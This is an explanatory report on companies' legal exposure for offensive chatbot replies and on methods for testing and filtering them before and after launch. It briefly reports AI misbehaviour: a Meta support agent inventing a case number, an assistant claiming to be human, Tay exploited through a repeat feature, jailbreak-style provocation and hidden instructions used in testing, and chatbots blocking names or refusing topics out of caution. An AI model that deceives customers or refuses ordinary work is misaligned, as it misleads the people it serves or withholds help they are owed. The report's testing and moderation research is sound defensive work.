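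If an employee harasses someone, the employer can defend itself under the Act by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the harassment. If a court treats a chatbot's words as the company's own, as courts have elsewhere, the company might lose this defence, which was written for the conduct of employees. It would then be worse off than if a person had typed the insult. There doesn't seem to be a leading harassment case about a chatbot yet, so this is a guess.

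American federal law is narrower. Workers generally have to show abuse that was severe or pervasive, so one racist reply from a human resources chatbot would rarely be enough, though the same reply every week might be. A customer who sues under the main federal law against racial discrimination in contracts has to prove that the discrimination was intentional and, usually, that the business prevented a purchase. The company's best defense would be that nobody intended to discriminate, but that defense is weaker if managers read the complaints and left the chatbot running. Some states go further. California's Unruh Act allows damages of at least $4,000 per violation, though it too usually requires intentional discrimination.

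The best-known AI cases under equality law concern decisions rather than insults. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job applicant over 40 says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. A federal judge in California first accepted that Workday, which only supplies the software, might be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

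An offensive output can still be evidence of unequal treatment. The AI interviewer that grew hostile when a man answered in gibberish would be a legal problem if it reacted the same way to a speech impairment. A politeness filter could also treat groups unequally. If it cut off 6% of customers who write in one ethnic group's dialect and 2% of everyone else, a British company would have to justify the difference, even if every message the filter sent was courteous.

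### When a company promises a safe assistant

Under consumer law, a rude reply can be evidence that a company's advert was false. For example, an Australian supermarket might advertise its shopping assistant as "safe, reliable and always respectful", and the assistant might then make a racist joke.

The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, even if the company didn't mean to mislead. A court would ask what an ordinary shopper would take the words to mean. "Always respectful" is a risky promise, because one racist joke contradicts it. "We test our assistant for offensive replies" is safer, if it's true. A court would presume that the company had no reasonable grounds for a promise about the future unless the company produced some evidence that it did. The supermarket would therefore need test records from before the advert.

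The regulator, a competitor or anyone else could ask a court to stop the advert. A customer seeking damages would have to show that the claim caused them a loss, which is difficult if they were only annoyed. The regulator can also seek penalties for false claims about a service's quality, and the maximum for a company is at least A$50 million.

The assistant's own statements can mislead too. According to one second-hand account, Woolworths' assistant, Olive, claimed to be a real person. If so, a business made a false claim to a shopper, though it is hard to see what the shopper lost by it.

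In 2013 Australia's High Court held that Google had not itself made the misleading claims in advertisements beside its search results, because the advertisers had written them and users would understand that. A company whose own assistant generates the words would struggle to use this defence. The Australian regulator's best-known AI case, brought against Microsoft in October 2025, concerns how the company presented a price rise after adding its Copilot assistant, not how Copilot behaves.

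A closer example is Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state's attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. It settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty, and agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. A company that wanted to claim an equally low rate of offensive replies would need to check about 300,000 typical replies without finding an offensive one to be 95% confident in the claim.

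### What regulators have done about Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok edited photographs to undress people, including children, when X users asked it to. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Such images are illegal almost everywhere, whether or not anyone is offended, so they are a much easier case for regulators than an insulting chatbot.

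The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission opened an investigation into X under the act in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle, a legal scholar, wrote about it. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. X had also called the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems right for a chatbot that anybody can summon under a post, since a platform could otherwise avoid the duty by giving its riskiest feature a separate name.

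The EU has fined X €120 million over matters such as its blue checkmarks, not over Grok. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in court with US government support.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, began its own investigation of X over Grok's sexual deepfakes in January 2026. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X responded by warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave technology companies weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The Grok investigation was still open in mid-October, when Ofcom published an update on it. The update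 also covered Ofcom's concern about how X removes hate and terrorist content that users report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster, blocking Grok within days of each other in January 2026 and restoring it within weeks. A block requires much less evidence than a fine, but it also stops harmless uses of the chatbot. In the US, the 2025 Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, after the person shown in it complains. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had finished enforcing its existing one.

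The EU applies the strictest of these duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. Few companies with a customer-service chatbot need to worry about them, because a chatbot like a parcel company's has far fewer users. Diena.lt's *ES griežtina taisykles, taikomas „ChatGPT“, „Reddit“ ir „Roblox“* reports that the EU has now added ChatGPT to the list.

### Does Section 230 protect a company's own AI?

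Section 230 is the American law that stops people from suing a website over what its users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

The argument for protecting AI output under Section 230 is that the words come from other people. A model learned them from millions of people's texts, and the user's question steers which ones appear. Courts have protected automated excerpts before. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by a man whose name appeared in a Google search result next to the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case in the same legal listing. An AI summary does a similar job with more rewriting. Congress also passed the law partly because services that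 fear lawsuits tend to delete lawful speech, and that concern applies equally to chatbots. The argument is strongest when a user pastes in an insult for translation, or when a chatbot accurately quotes an abusive review.

But the search excerpt showed words that were on the page. Wolf River says that none of the pages Google cited mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general. If so, Google's system created that claim, and no one else provided it. For this reason, Volokh and Bambauer say in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. An outside brief in the Walters case also warned against immunity, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. Google's motion against Starbuck argued about damages, publication and malice but not Section 230, which suggests that its lawyers doubted that defence would succeed.

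A shop that buys its chatbot could argue, as Google can't, that the model's developer is the other provider and that the shop only passed the words on. A court might accept this if the shop installed the chatbot unchanged. But if the shop wrote a system prompt telling the chatbot to be cheeky, it probably helped to develop the cheeky replies. The argument is close to hopeless for an advert, because the company chose to publish it.

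### Is the output protected speech?

The US First Amendment stops the government from punishing speech merely because it offends. Companies have free-speech rights too, and a developer that decides how its chatbot should talk about religion or politics is making choices much like an editor's. Users also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. If AI output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it, which would be far worse than some offensive outputs.

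The opposing argument is that speech requires a speaker who intends to express something. Nobody at Google wanted to tell a student to die, so punishing Google for that message would not suppress anyone's opinion. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage of a case about a teenager who killed himself after using the chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question.

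The argument from users' rights seems strong enough to give most output free-speech protection, but that would not end these cases. Human speech is also protected, and people still win defamation and harassment claims over it. Protection would mainly preserve the requirement to prove fault in defamation cases and block any American law that simply banned offensive chatbots.

A company also can't easily claim both free speech and Section 230 protection for the same words, because it would have to argue that the output expresses its own choices and that the information came from somebody else. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 didn't fully protect them.

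### Would wide liability make chatbots useless?

Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that liability will make AI search cautious, and that it will stop naming businesses when the evidence about them is ambiguous. ChatGPT has already done something similar with people. In late 2024, users found that it broke off whenever a reply would have contained certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who it had falsely said went to prison for bribery. Blocking the name stopped the false claim, but also stopped ChatGPT from mentioning anyone else called Brian Hood.

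Liability can lead a company to withhold useful answers because it bears all the legal risk but collects only a little of the benefit. Suppose each answer about a local builder earns the company one cent and is worth 20 cents to the reader. If one answer in 100,000 costs the company $10,000 in damages, the expected cost is ten cents per answer. The company will stop answering, even though the answers are worth twice as much to readers as the errors cost. For the same reason, a customer-service chatbot might refuse to discuss anything connected with race.

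This is a good argument against automatic liability for every mistake, but it doesn't justify immunity. The builder loses the $10,000 whether or not the company has to compensate them. If the answers were worth only five cents to readers, they would do more harm than good, and a company with immunity would keep giving them because it would still earn its cent.

Requiring fault solves part of the problem, since a company that has taken reasonable care can let its AI answer questions without being liable for every error. Making companies liable only after a specific complaint solves more of it, because they don't have to guess in advance which answers will be wrong. But a dishonest builder could complain about a true and useful warning, and removing the warning would be cheaper for the company than finding out who was right.

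## How can a company test for offensive outputs before launch?

A company can learn a lot about what its chatbot will say to customers by holding a few thousand test conversations with it before launch. Staff list what the chatbot must not say, collect conversations that might lead it to say those things, run each one several times, score the replies, fix the faults and run everything again. They need to test the whole system, because a model that behaves well alone may not do so once the system prompt, company data and filters are added. Most of the research on these steps concerns hate speech, stereotypes or ordinary software defects rather than rude customer service.

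### What it must not say, and to whom

Suppose a phone company is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about accounts. "Be respectful" is a poor rule for testers, because two of them can disagree about whether the same reply broke it. A better rule describes a situation, the people who would be offended and a reply that would break the rule.

| Situation | Who would mind | A reply that fails |
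|---|---|---|
| A widow closes her husband's account | Bereaved customers | A cheerful offer to win him back |
| A customer writes in broken English | People using a second language | A remark about the spelling |
| A man adds his husband to a family plan | Same-sex couples | A question it wouldn't ask about a wife |
| A customer swears about a bill | Angry customers | Swearing back |
| Someone asks about coverage in a poor district | Residents, who may never use the chatbot | A joke about the district |

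The test list also needs questions that the chatbot must answer. Otherwise, a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. Virgin Money's chatbot, which objected to a customer's use of the bank's name, would have failed such a test.

The company should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. It might allow no slurs and at most one tactless remark in 1,000 conversations. If managers choose the mark afterwards, with the launch a week away, they will probably find reasons to accept 12 failures.

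### Where the test conversations come from

A random sample of real conversations is the best guide to how often the chatbot will offend. A company without an old chatbot can use emails and call transcripts with the personal details removed, although people tease chatbots in ways they wouldn't tease an employee. Most conversations in the sample are unlikely to draw out offensive replies, so the company also has to test the chatbot with messages meant to provoke them.

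Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, show how to do this cheaply. They searched a public collection of millions of messages to ChatGPT for ones likely to elicit flattery, invented personal lives (such as the relatives that annoyed callers to Woolworths' Olive) and similar faults. Using a strong model to screen every message would have cost too much, so a small model screened them all, a better one screened what remained, and a strong one made the final selection. This produced 1,047 candidates, of which 322 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable messages. They then used models to rewrite near misses to make a fault more likely, which added 647 messages. Seven people who tried to tell the rewritten messages from real ones did worse than chance.

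Anything the small model overlooks never reaches the strong one, which is another reason to keep the random sample.

Staff who handle complaints can suggest sensitive situations to test, such as deaths, debts, illnesses and divorces. Testers should then change one detail at a time. For example, if the chatbot asks a man for proof that he is married to his husband, the request looks like routine procedure on its own. A tester can discover the unequal treatment by sending the same message about a wife and seeing that the chatbot doesn't ask for proof.

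Testers should deliberately provoke the chatbot by being rude, asking it for abuse, continuing to ask after it refuses and hiding instructions in any text it reads. DPD's customer and Grok's users did roughly this. People who didn't build the system are likely to be better at this, since they have no stake in whether it passes.

Some of the tests have to run for several exchanges, because a company that tests only first replies will miss a chatbot that gets worse later in a conversation. Huang and colleagues also collected 229 conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine and a later one was not. When they tested newer models on these conversations, the models broke the rules more often than they had on opening messages.

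### Why one run is not enough

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a kind reply one time and a tactless one the next. Suppose a chatbot makes a bad joke in 2% of its replies to widows. A tester who sends a widow's message once has a 2% chance of seeing the joke. The chance rises to 18% with ten tries and 64% with 50. If 5,000 widows write in over a year, about 100 will get the joke.

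*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

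A phone company can use the exam's method, but the percentages don't carry over, because the exam doesn't measure offence and its questions came from ones that some model had already got wrong. Testers should run each conversation several times, reword it, and pass it only if every reply is acceptable. They should run sensitive conversations far more often than questions about roaming charges.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

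If a chatbot offends in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A company that sees no offensive outputs in n tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 offensive replies in a million conversations. A single failure in the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million clean tests.

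Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for small samples too. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applies it to the automated checker of a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. People found 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, and the checker had caught none of them. By the rule of three, the checker's true catch rate for such defects might still be as high as 13% (3 divided by 23).

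The limit holds only if the tests are independent. Running 300 conversations ten times each produces 3,000 results, but repeating one question ten times reveals little about the questions the company didn't ask. If the wording of a question alone determined whether the chatbot offended, n would be 300 and the limit would be 1%. The real n is somewhere between 300 and 3,000, so it's safer to count different conversations than runs.

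The rule also fails when the tests don't resemble real use. Suppose 1% of the phone company's customers write about a death, and the chatbot says something tactless to a fifth of them. That is 0.2% of all conversations, or 2,000 in a million. If the company tests only billing questions, it could easily get 3,000 clean results and announce a limit of 0.1%, which is correct for billing questions but half the true rate for all conversations. A random sample of 3,000 real conversations would include about 30 on deaths, and would almost certainly expose the problem.

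Adding difficult tests can make the failure rate look too high. If the company adds 200 conversations about deaths and finds 40 failures, it should multiply the 20% failure rate in those conversations by their 1% share of real traffic, which again gives 0.2%. Reporting 40 failures in 3,200 conversations would give 1.25%. Tests that provoke the system are harder to weight this way, because nobody knows before launch how many customers will try to provoke it.

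### People or a model as the scorer

Three people who each spend 30 seconds on each of 3,000 replies will need 75 hours in total to score them. A company can do that once before launch, with raters from the groups the replies might offend, though it will still have to decide what to do when the raters disagree. It can't repeat the process every time somebody edits the system prompt, so most companies will want a model to do some of the scoring.

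*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label text as hateful or not, and lists the cost of using it as $15. The paper compared the model's labels with human ones on 7,838 texts from an earlier study. The model caught 92% of the hateful texts but wrongly flagged 748 of the roughly 4,200 acceptable ones, or about 18%. It would presumably raise far fewer false alarms on replies about phone bills, because researchers had produced many of the test texts by provoking models, so even the acceptable ones could be full of swearing. A phone company has to measure the false alarm rate on its own replies, since nearly all of them are acceptable and a scorer that wrongly flagged 18% of those would be useless.

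The scorer was also better at judging text about some groups than others. On a scale that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 for text about Christians, 0.76 for text about Black people and 0.75 for text about Asian people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) similarly found that in 82 of 126 pairings of a model with a targeted group, the model's threshold for calling a comment hateful shifted reliably with the group. A company that relies on one overall accuracy figure could therefore have a scorer that works worst for the customers it's most worried about without knowing it.

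Automated scorers look even less accurate when compared with raters from the affected groups. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues asked 828 Americans to rate posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Mexicans. Each post had three raters from the group and three from outside it. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and the outsiders were more likely to call a post toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool matched the group's own ratings 63.6% of the time, and the best general model, GPT-o4-mini, matched them 69.7% of the time. Since about 40% of the posts were toxic, a scorer that approved everything would have been right roughly 60% of the time. Chatbot replies always appear within a conversation, and GPT-o4-mini's accuracy fell to 65.2% when the posts were shown with theirs.

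Those percentages probably understate how well the scorers perform. A panel of three is small, and members of the same group agreed only moderately, so some of the scorers' "errors" will be cases where three other members would have given the same answer as the scorer. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. Its main collection contains 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group it targets. For women, one estimate from a model came about as close to the group's average as the combined ratings of three to five women. People who guessed the group's views did worse than the models and tended to underestimate how many members would object.

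So a company should probably ask its scorer "What share of this group would object?" rather than "Is this offensive?" It should also check whether having the model reason at length first improves the estimates, because in that study it could make them worse. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, such as elderly Samoan women in Auckland, and people in such groups are also hard to recruit.

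A company can't easily make scores more reliable by adding more models as scorers. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, the models' ratings for cultural sensitivity agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

Two numbers describe a scorer's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of offensive replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The flagged replies are a mixture of correct flags and false positives:

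observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI scorers. Suppose a scorer flags 0.8% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. The true rate is 0.003 / 0.795, or about 0.38%, less than half of what the scorer reported. In a test of 10,000 replies, the numbers would look like this:

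| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Acceptable | 50 | 9,912 | 9,962 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Even though the scorer correctly passes 99.5% of acceptable replies, most of its flags are false alarms because acceptable replies far outnumber offensive ones.

To learn the two numbers, the company needs a calibration set of replies labelled by both people and the scorer. For offensive replies, this set has to be very large. In the example, a specificity of 99.2% would mean a true rate of zero, while 100% would mean a true rate of 1%. Even with 2,000 hand-checked acceptable replies, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points either way, as big as the estimate. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled answers are enough, but there the company wants only to place the rate within a range ten percentage points wide.

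The formula has other limits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the scorer flags fewer replies than its false alarms alone should produce, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to study peer review, sets such results to zero. Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on the right label or have some rule for settling it, which is a large assumption when judging offence.

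A phone company can avoid most of this trouble by having people read all 80 flagged replies. They would find about 30 offensive ones, and dividing 30 by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of about 38 offensive replies in total, without using the specificity. This works only because offensive replies are rare and few replies are flagged.

The scorer's sensitivity is harder to check. Someone who read 500 of the passed replies would have less than an even chance of finding any of the eight offensive ones the scorer missed. It works better to test the scorer on a few hundred replies that people already consider offensive, taken from old complaints or written for the test. Offensive replies can make up a much larger share of the test set than of real output, as long as they are about as hard to spot as real ones, because obvious slurs would make the scorer look better than it is.

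When the scorer flags nothing, no formula can show whether the chatbot is faultless or the scorer is broken. At the coffee brand, the scorer was more or less broken. Zhang and colleagues found that the scoring model had noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, but the program that decided whether a conversation passed never read those notes. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed or broke a fixed rule. The suspected faults concerned orders and shopping carts, not offence, and the researchers work for a company, Lumivate, but anybody could make the same mistake. Before trusting a clean result, testers should insert some plainly offensive replies and check that the scorer fails them.

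### Fixing one thing without breaking another

The repair depends on the source of the fault. A tactless script needs rewriting, a wrong date in the company's data needs correcting, and a model that jokes with widows may need a new instruction or have to be replaced.

The wording of an instruction can determine whether it works. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared short stories that models wrote under three sets of instructions. Telling the models not to stereotype reduced harmful stereotypes, but telling them to write diverse and inclusive characters made no clear difference. A company could easily choose the second instruction and assume it had dealt with the problem.

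After each repair, testers rerun every conversation in the test set, including those the chatbot already handled well. Programmers call this regression testing. It would have helped with Gemini's overcorrected images and with the coffee brand's chatbot. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed a later batch of conversations, they found several faults that earlier repairs were supposed to have removed. Every conversation that has failed should therefore stay in the test set permanently.

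Any change to the model, the instructions or the company data needs testing too. DPD's chatbot swore and Grok posted antisemitic content after updates. Even a harmless-looking change to company data can cause offence, because a joke from a new page for the marketing team can end up in a reply to somebody whose phone was stolen. A few hundred test conversations are probably enough for a small edit, while a new model needs the full set. The provider may also alter the model, so it's worth running the tests every month or so even when the company has changed nothing.

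A chatbot's score can get worse between tests because the scoring changed, even if the chatbot didn't. Becker and colleagues repeated an older study on several models, including the same version of a downloadable model called OPT. They counted 742 hateful texts from OPT, where the earlier researchers had counted 310. People had labelled the earlier texts, but a model labelled most of the later ones, and human and model labels disagreed more on OPT's texts than on any other model's. A company that switches scorers should have the new one score the old replies before concluding that the chatbot got worse.

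Repeated fixing also undermines the rule of three. If staff keep adjusting the instructions until the chatbot passes all 3,000 tests, they have shown only that it can pass those tests. The 0.1% limit applies only to conversations that nobody used to make the fixes. Huang and colleagues addressed a similar problem by publishing their opening messages and keeping the longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the publication, broke the fewest rules on both sets, so they had not simply learned the public messages. A company can do the same by keeping a third of its tests unused until the week before launch.

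### What tests of current models find

Well-trained models now seldom produce openly hateful text, even when someone is trying to get it. Becker and colleagues gave each of nine models 1,836 requests about 34 groups. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful text. They declined about 83% of the requests, but this doesn't necessarily show overcaution, since five-sixths of the requests either asked for something hostile or used a known trick. Mistral-7B, a small model that anybody can download, produced 1,253 hateful texts from the same requests. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the study is better evidence of the gap between models than of how the best ones behave. A company that moves its chatbot to a cheaper model should assume that its old test results no longer apply.

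Stereotypes have proved harder to remove. Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. They gave the main character one trait, such as a religion or a job, and recorded the other traits the model made up. Then they looked for pairs of traits that occurred together at least twice as often as expected, and asked 247 people in the UK which pairs reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs. In stories from 12 of the 23 models, Jewish characters disproportionately worked in finance.

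A single story about a Jewish character who works in finance need not offend anybody, since plenty of Jewish people do. The pattern appears only across hundreds of stories, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will approve them all. A company that generates thousands of adverts or customer stories should count how often it gives each role to characters from each group. Standard tests may not reveal the problem, since one of the Claude models scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of bias.

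Testing in English alone isn't enough. About half of the harmful pairs that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) tested six models using 12,000 Reddit posts written locally in English, Spanish, French and German. In all four languages, the models favoured one answer over another most strongly on religion. They did so on gender most strongly in Spanish, and on race most strongly in German. Models sold by subscription showed weaker preferences than downloadable ones. Sun points out that favouring one answer isn't the same as agreeing with a stereotype.

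*StereoTales* warrants some caution because most of the researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing, and the British raters were not necessarily members of the groups concerned. It tested the best models available in early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But within the study, larger and more capable models were no less prone to stereotypes. Huang and colleagues found something similar for flattery and invented personal lives in models released as late as September 2026. Grok 4.7 broke 13.8% of the rules they checked, while Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model on general tests, broke 28.6%, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model will behave best. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose messages that had elicited these faults in older models. Grok's figure had been 67.3% about 19 months earlier, so developers can evidently reduce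 such faults when they try.

### Can anyone foresee an open conversation?

Customers can type anything, and each reply gives them something new to respond to. On this view, a test set covers only failures that somebody has already imagined, so it will miss the one that ends up in the newspapers.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay seems to show why companies should test for deliberate misuse as well as ordinary use. Before launch, Microsoft built filters, ran studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay in various conditions, as Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*. These tests were mostly meant to ensure that people would enjoy talking to Tay, and Microsoft didn't foresee a coordinated attack. The attackers relied partly on a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. A tester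 who considered how a malicious user could exploit each feature might well have identified that risk.

By reading the responses to random tests, testers can usually find common faults they hadn't imagined in advance, but they will probably miss rare ones. A fault that affects one conversation in 500 would offend 2,000 customers in a million, and has a 99.8% chance of appearing in 3,000 random tests. The chance falls to 0.3% for a fault that affects one conversation in a million, which would offend only one of those customers.

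Tests can give some warning of failures that did not occur during testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each test question would produce a bad reply, rather than grading it pass or fail. They did this by running the question many times or calculating p directly from the model. They converted each p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fitted that line to the ten worst questions in a test to estimate p for the worst question in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

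The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, studied dangerous instructions rather than insults, and the forecast depends on test questions that resemble real ones. A factor of ten is also a wide margin. Still, a company that has seen no failures and wants to know whether to expect any can learn more from the forecast than from a clean test report.

A message like the one that told a Michigan student to die may be too rare for any affordable test to find, so the company also needs to check live replies.

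## What can catch offensive outputs after launch?

A company can block an offensive reply before the customer reads it, or find it afterwards and prevent similar ones. For example, if a widow asks a phone company's chatbot to close her husband's account, the company could prevent a tactless answer at several points, but a safeguard at any of them makes the chatbot slower, more expensive or less useful.

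### Before the reply reaches her

The software can first check whether the chatbot should handle a customer's question. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in March 2026, customers of the restaurant chain Chipotle got its AI agent to answer coding questions. A chatbot that discusses only bills and coverage has fewer opportunities to offend, though it also turns away people with unusual but reasonable questions.

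For a sensitive subject such as a death, the software can skip the model and send an answer that an employee wrote and a manager approved. This is quicker and cheaper than generating one, but everyone gets the same words, and somebody has to keep them up to date. Approved answers can still cause problems, as Woolworths' old birthday lines for Olive did, although someone had presumably approved them.

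Approved wording also doesn't help if the software can't retrieve it. On 14 July 2026, a supplier's fault disrupted Gorgias' customer service AI agent for businesses. For ten and a half hours, the agent sometimes failed to retrieve help articles and guidance, and could answer using only the conversation, according to Gorgias' *AI Agent knowledge retrieval degradation* (2026). When a lookup fails on a sensitive subject, the software should hold the reply and bring in a person.

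If the model does write the reply, an output filter can score it before the widow sees it. She waits a little longer, because the chatbot can't display words as the model produces them. The commercial filters priced in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cost between nothing and $0.0005 per 100 characters, so checking a million replies of 500 characters would have cost at most $2,500.

Transferring a customer to an employee is often the kindest option, and the most expensive. The transfer also has to actually happen. Mitchell reports that in April 2026 Meta's support agent told a customer, Daniel Fisk Bennett, that it was passing his case to a person and gave him a case number. When he challenged it, the agent replied that it had made the number up. The software that opens the case should issue the number, so that the model can't invent one.

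### Ten thousand flags for 95 insults

Suppose the chatbot writes a million replies, of which 100 are offensive. The filter catches 95% of the offensive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are right, and five offensive replies still get through.

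If the company blocks every flagged reply automatically, about 105 customers lose an acceptable answer for each offensive one it stops. That is worth it if the offensive reply tells somebody to die, but not if it is a feeble joke about roaming charges. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 27% of customers said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If wrongly blocked customers reacted the same way, the filter would put about 7,300 people off the chatbot to protect 95 from an offensive reply. The real number would be lower, since many would rephrase the question.

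Having reviewers check the flags instead would take 84 hours at 30 seconds per flag. That is about half of one person's job if the million replies are a month's traffic, or the work of ten or eleven people if they are a day's. Customers in a live chat won't wait for a review. Reviewers will also miss some of the offensive replies, because only one flag in 106 is right and people tend to overlook things they rarely find.

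A cheaper option for live chat is to have the model try again when the filter flags a reply. If the flag was wrong, the customer still gets an answer after a few more seconds. This works if the wording triggered the filter, but if the subject did, the filter will probably flag the second attempt too, and the software should then transfer the customer.

Most filters give each reply a score and let the company choose the cut-off, so the company can also treat high and low scores differently. Suppose that at a much stricter cut-off the filter catches only 60 of the 100 offensive replies but wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. The company could reasonably block all 160 flagged replies, of which 60 are offensive. The other 9,934 replies flagged at the looser cut-off include 35 offensive ones, and the company can have the system try these again or send them to a reviewer.

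Real filters have the same difficulty. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, used native speakers' labels for 540,000 tweets from September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful, which is 29 times the rate of offensive replies in the example. On every filter, any cut-off that caught most of the hateful tweets also flagged many acceptable ones. But the filters ranked tweets well, and about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% that scored highest. The researchers therefore recommend using filters to choose what people read first, and leaving the moderation decision to people.

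The same filters may work better for a company than for Twitter. Many of the false alarms were rude or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. Those were errors in a study of hate speech, but a phone company would want to catch a reply like that.

### Whose words do filters get wrong?

A filter's error rate can be much higher for some languages and groups than its average. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five freely available filters in 11 languages. The table gives results for two of the more capable ones, PolyGuard and the larger version of Qwen3Guard.

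| Language | Harmless text flagged, Qwen3Guard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard | Harmless text flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

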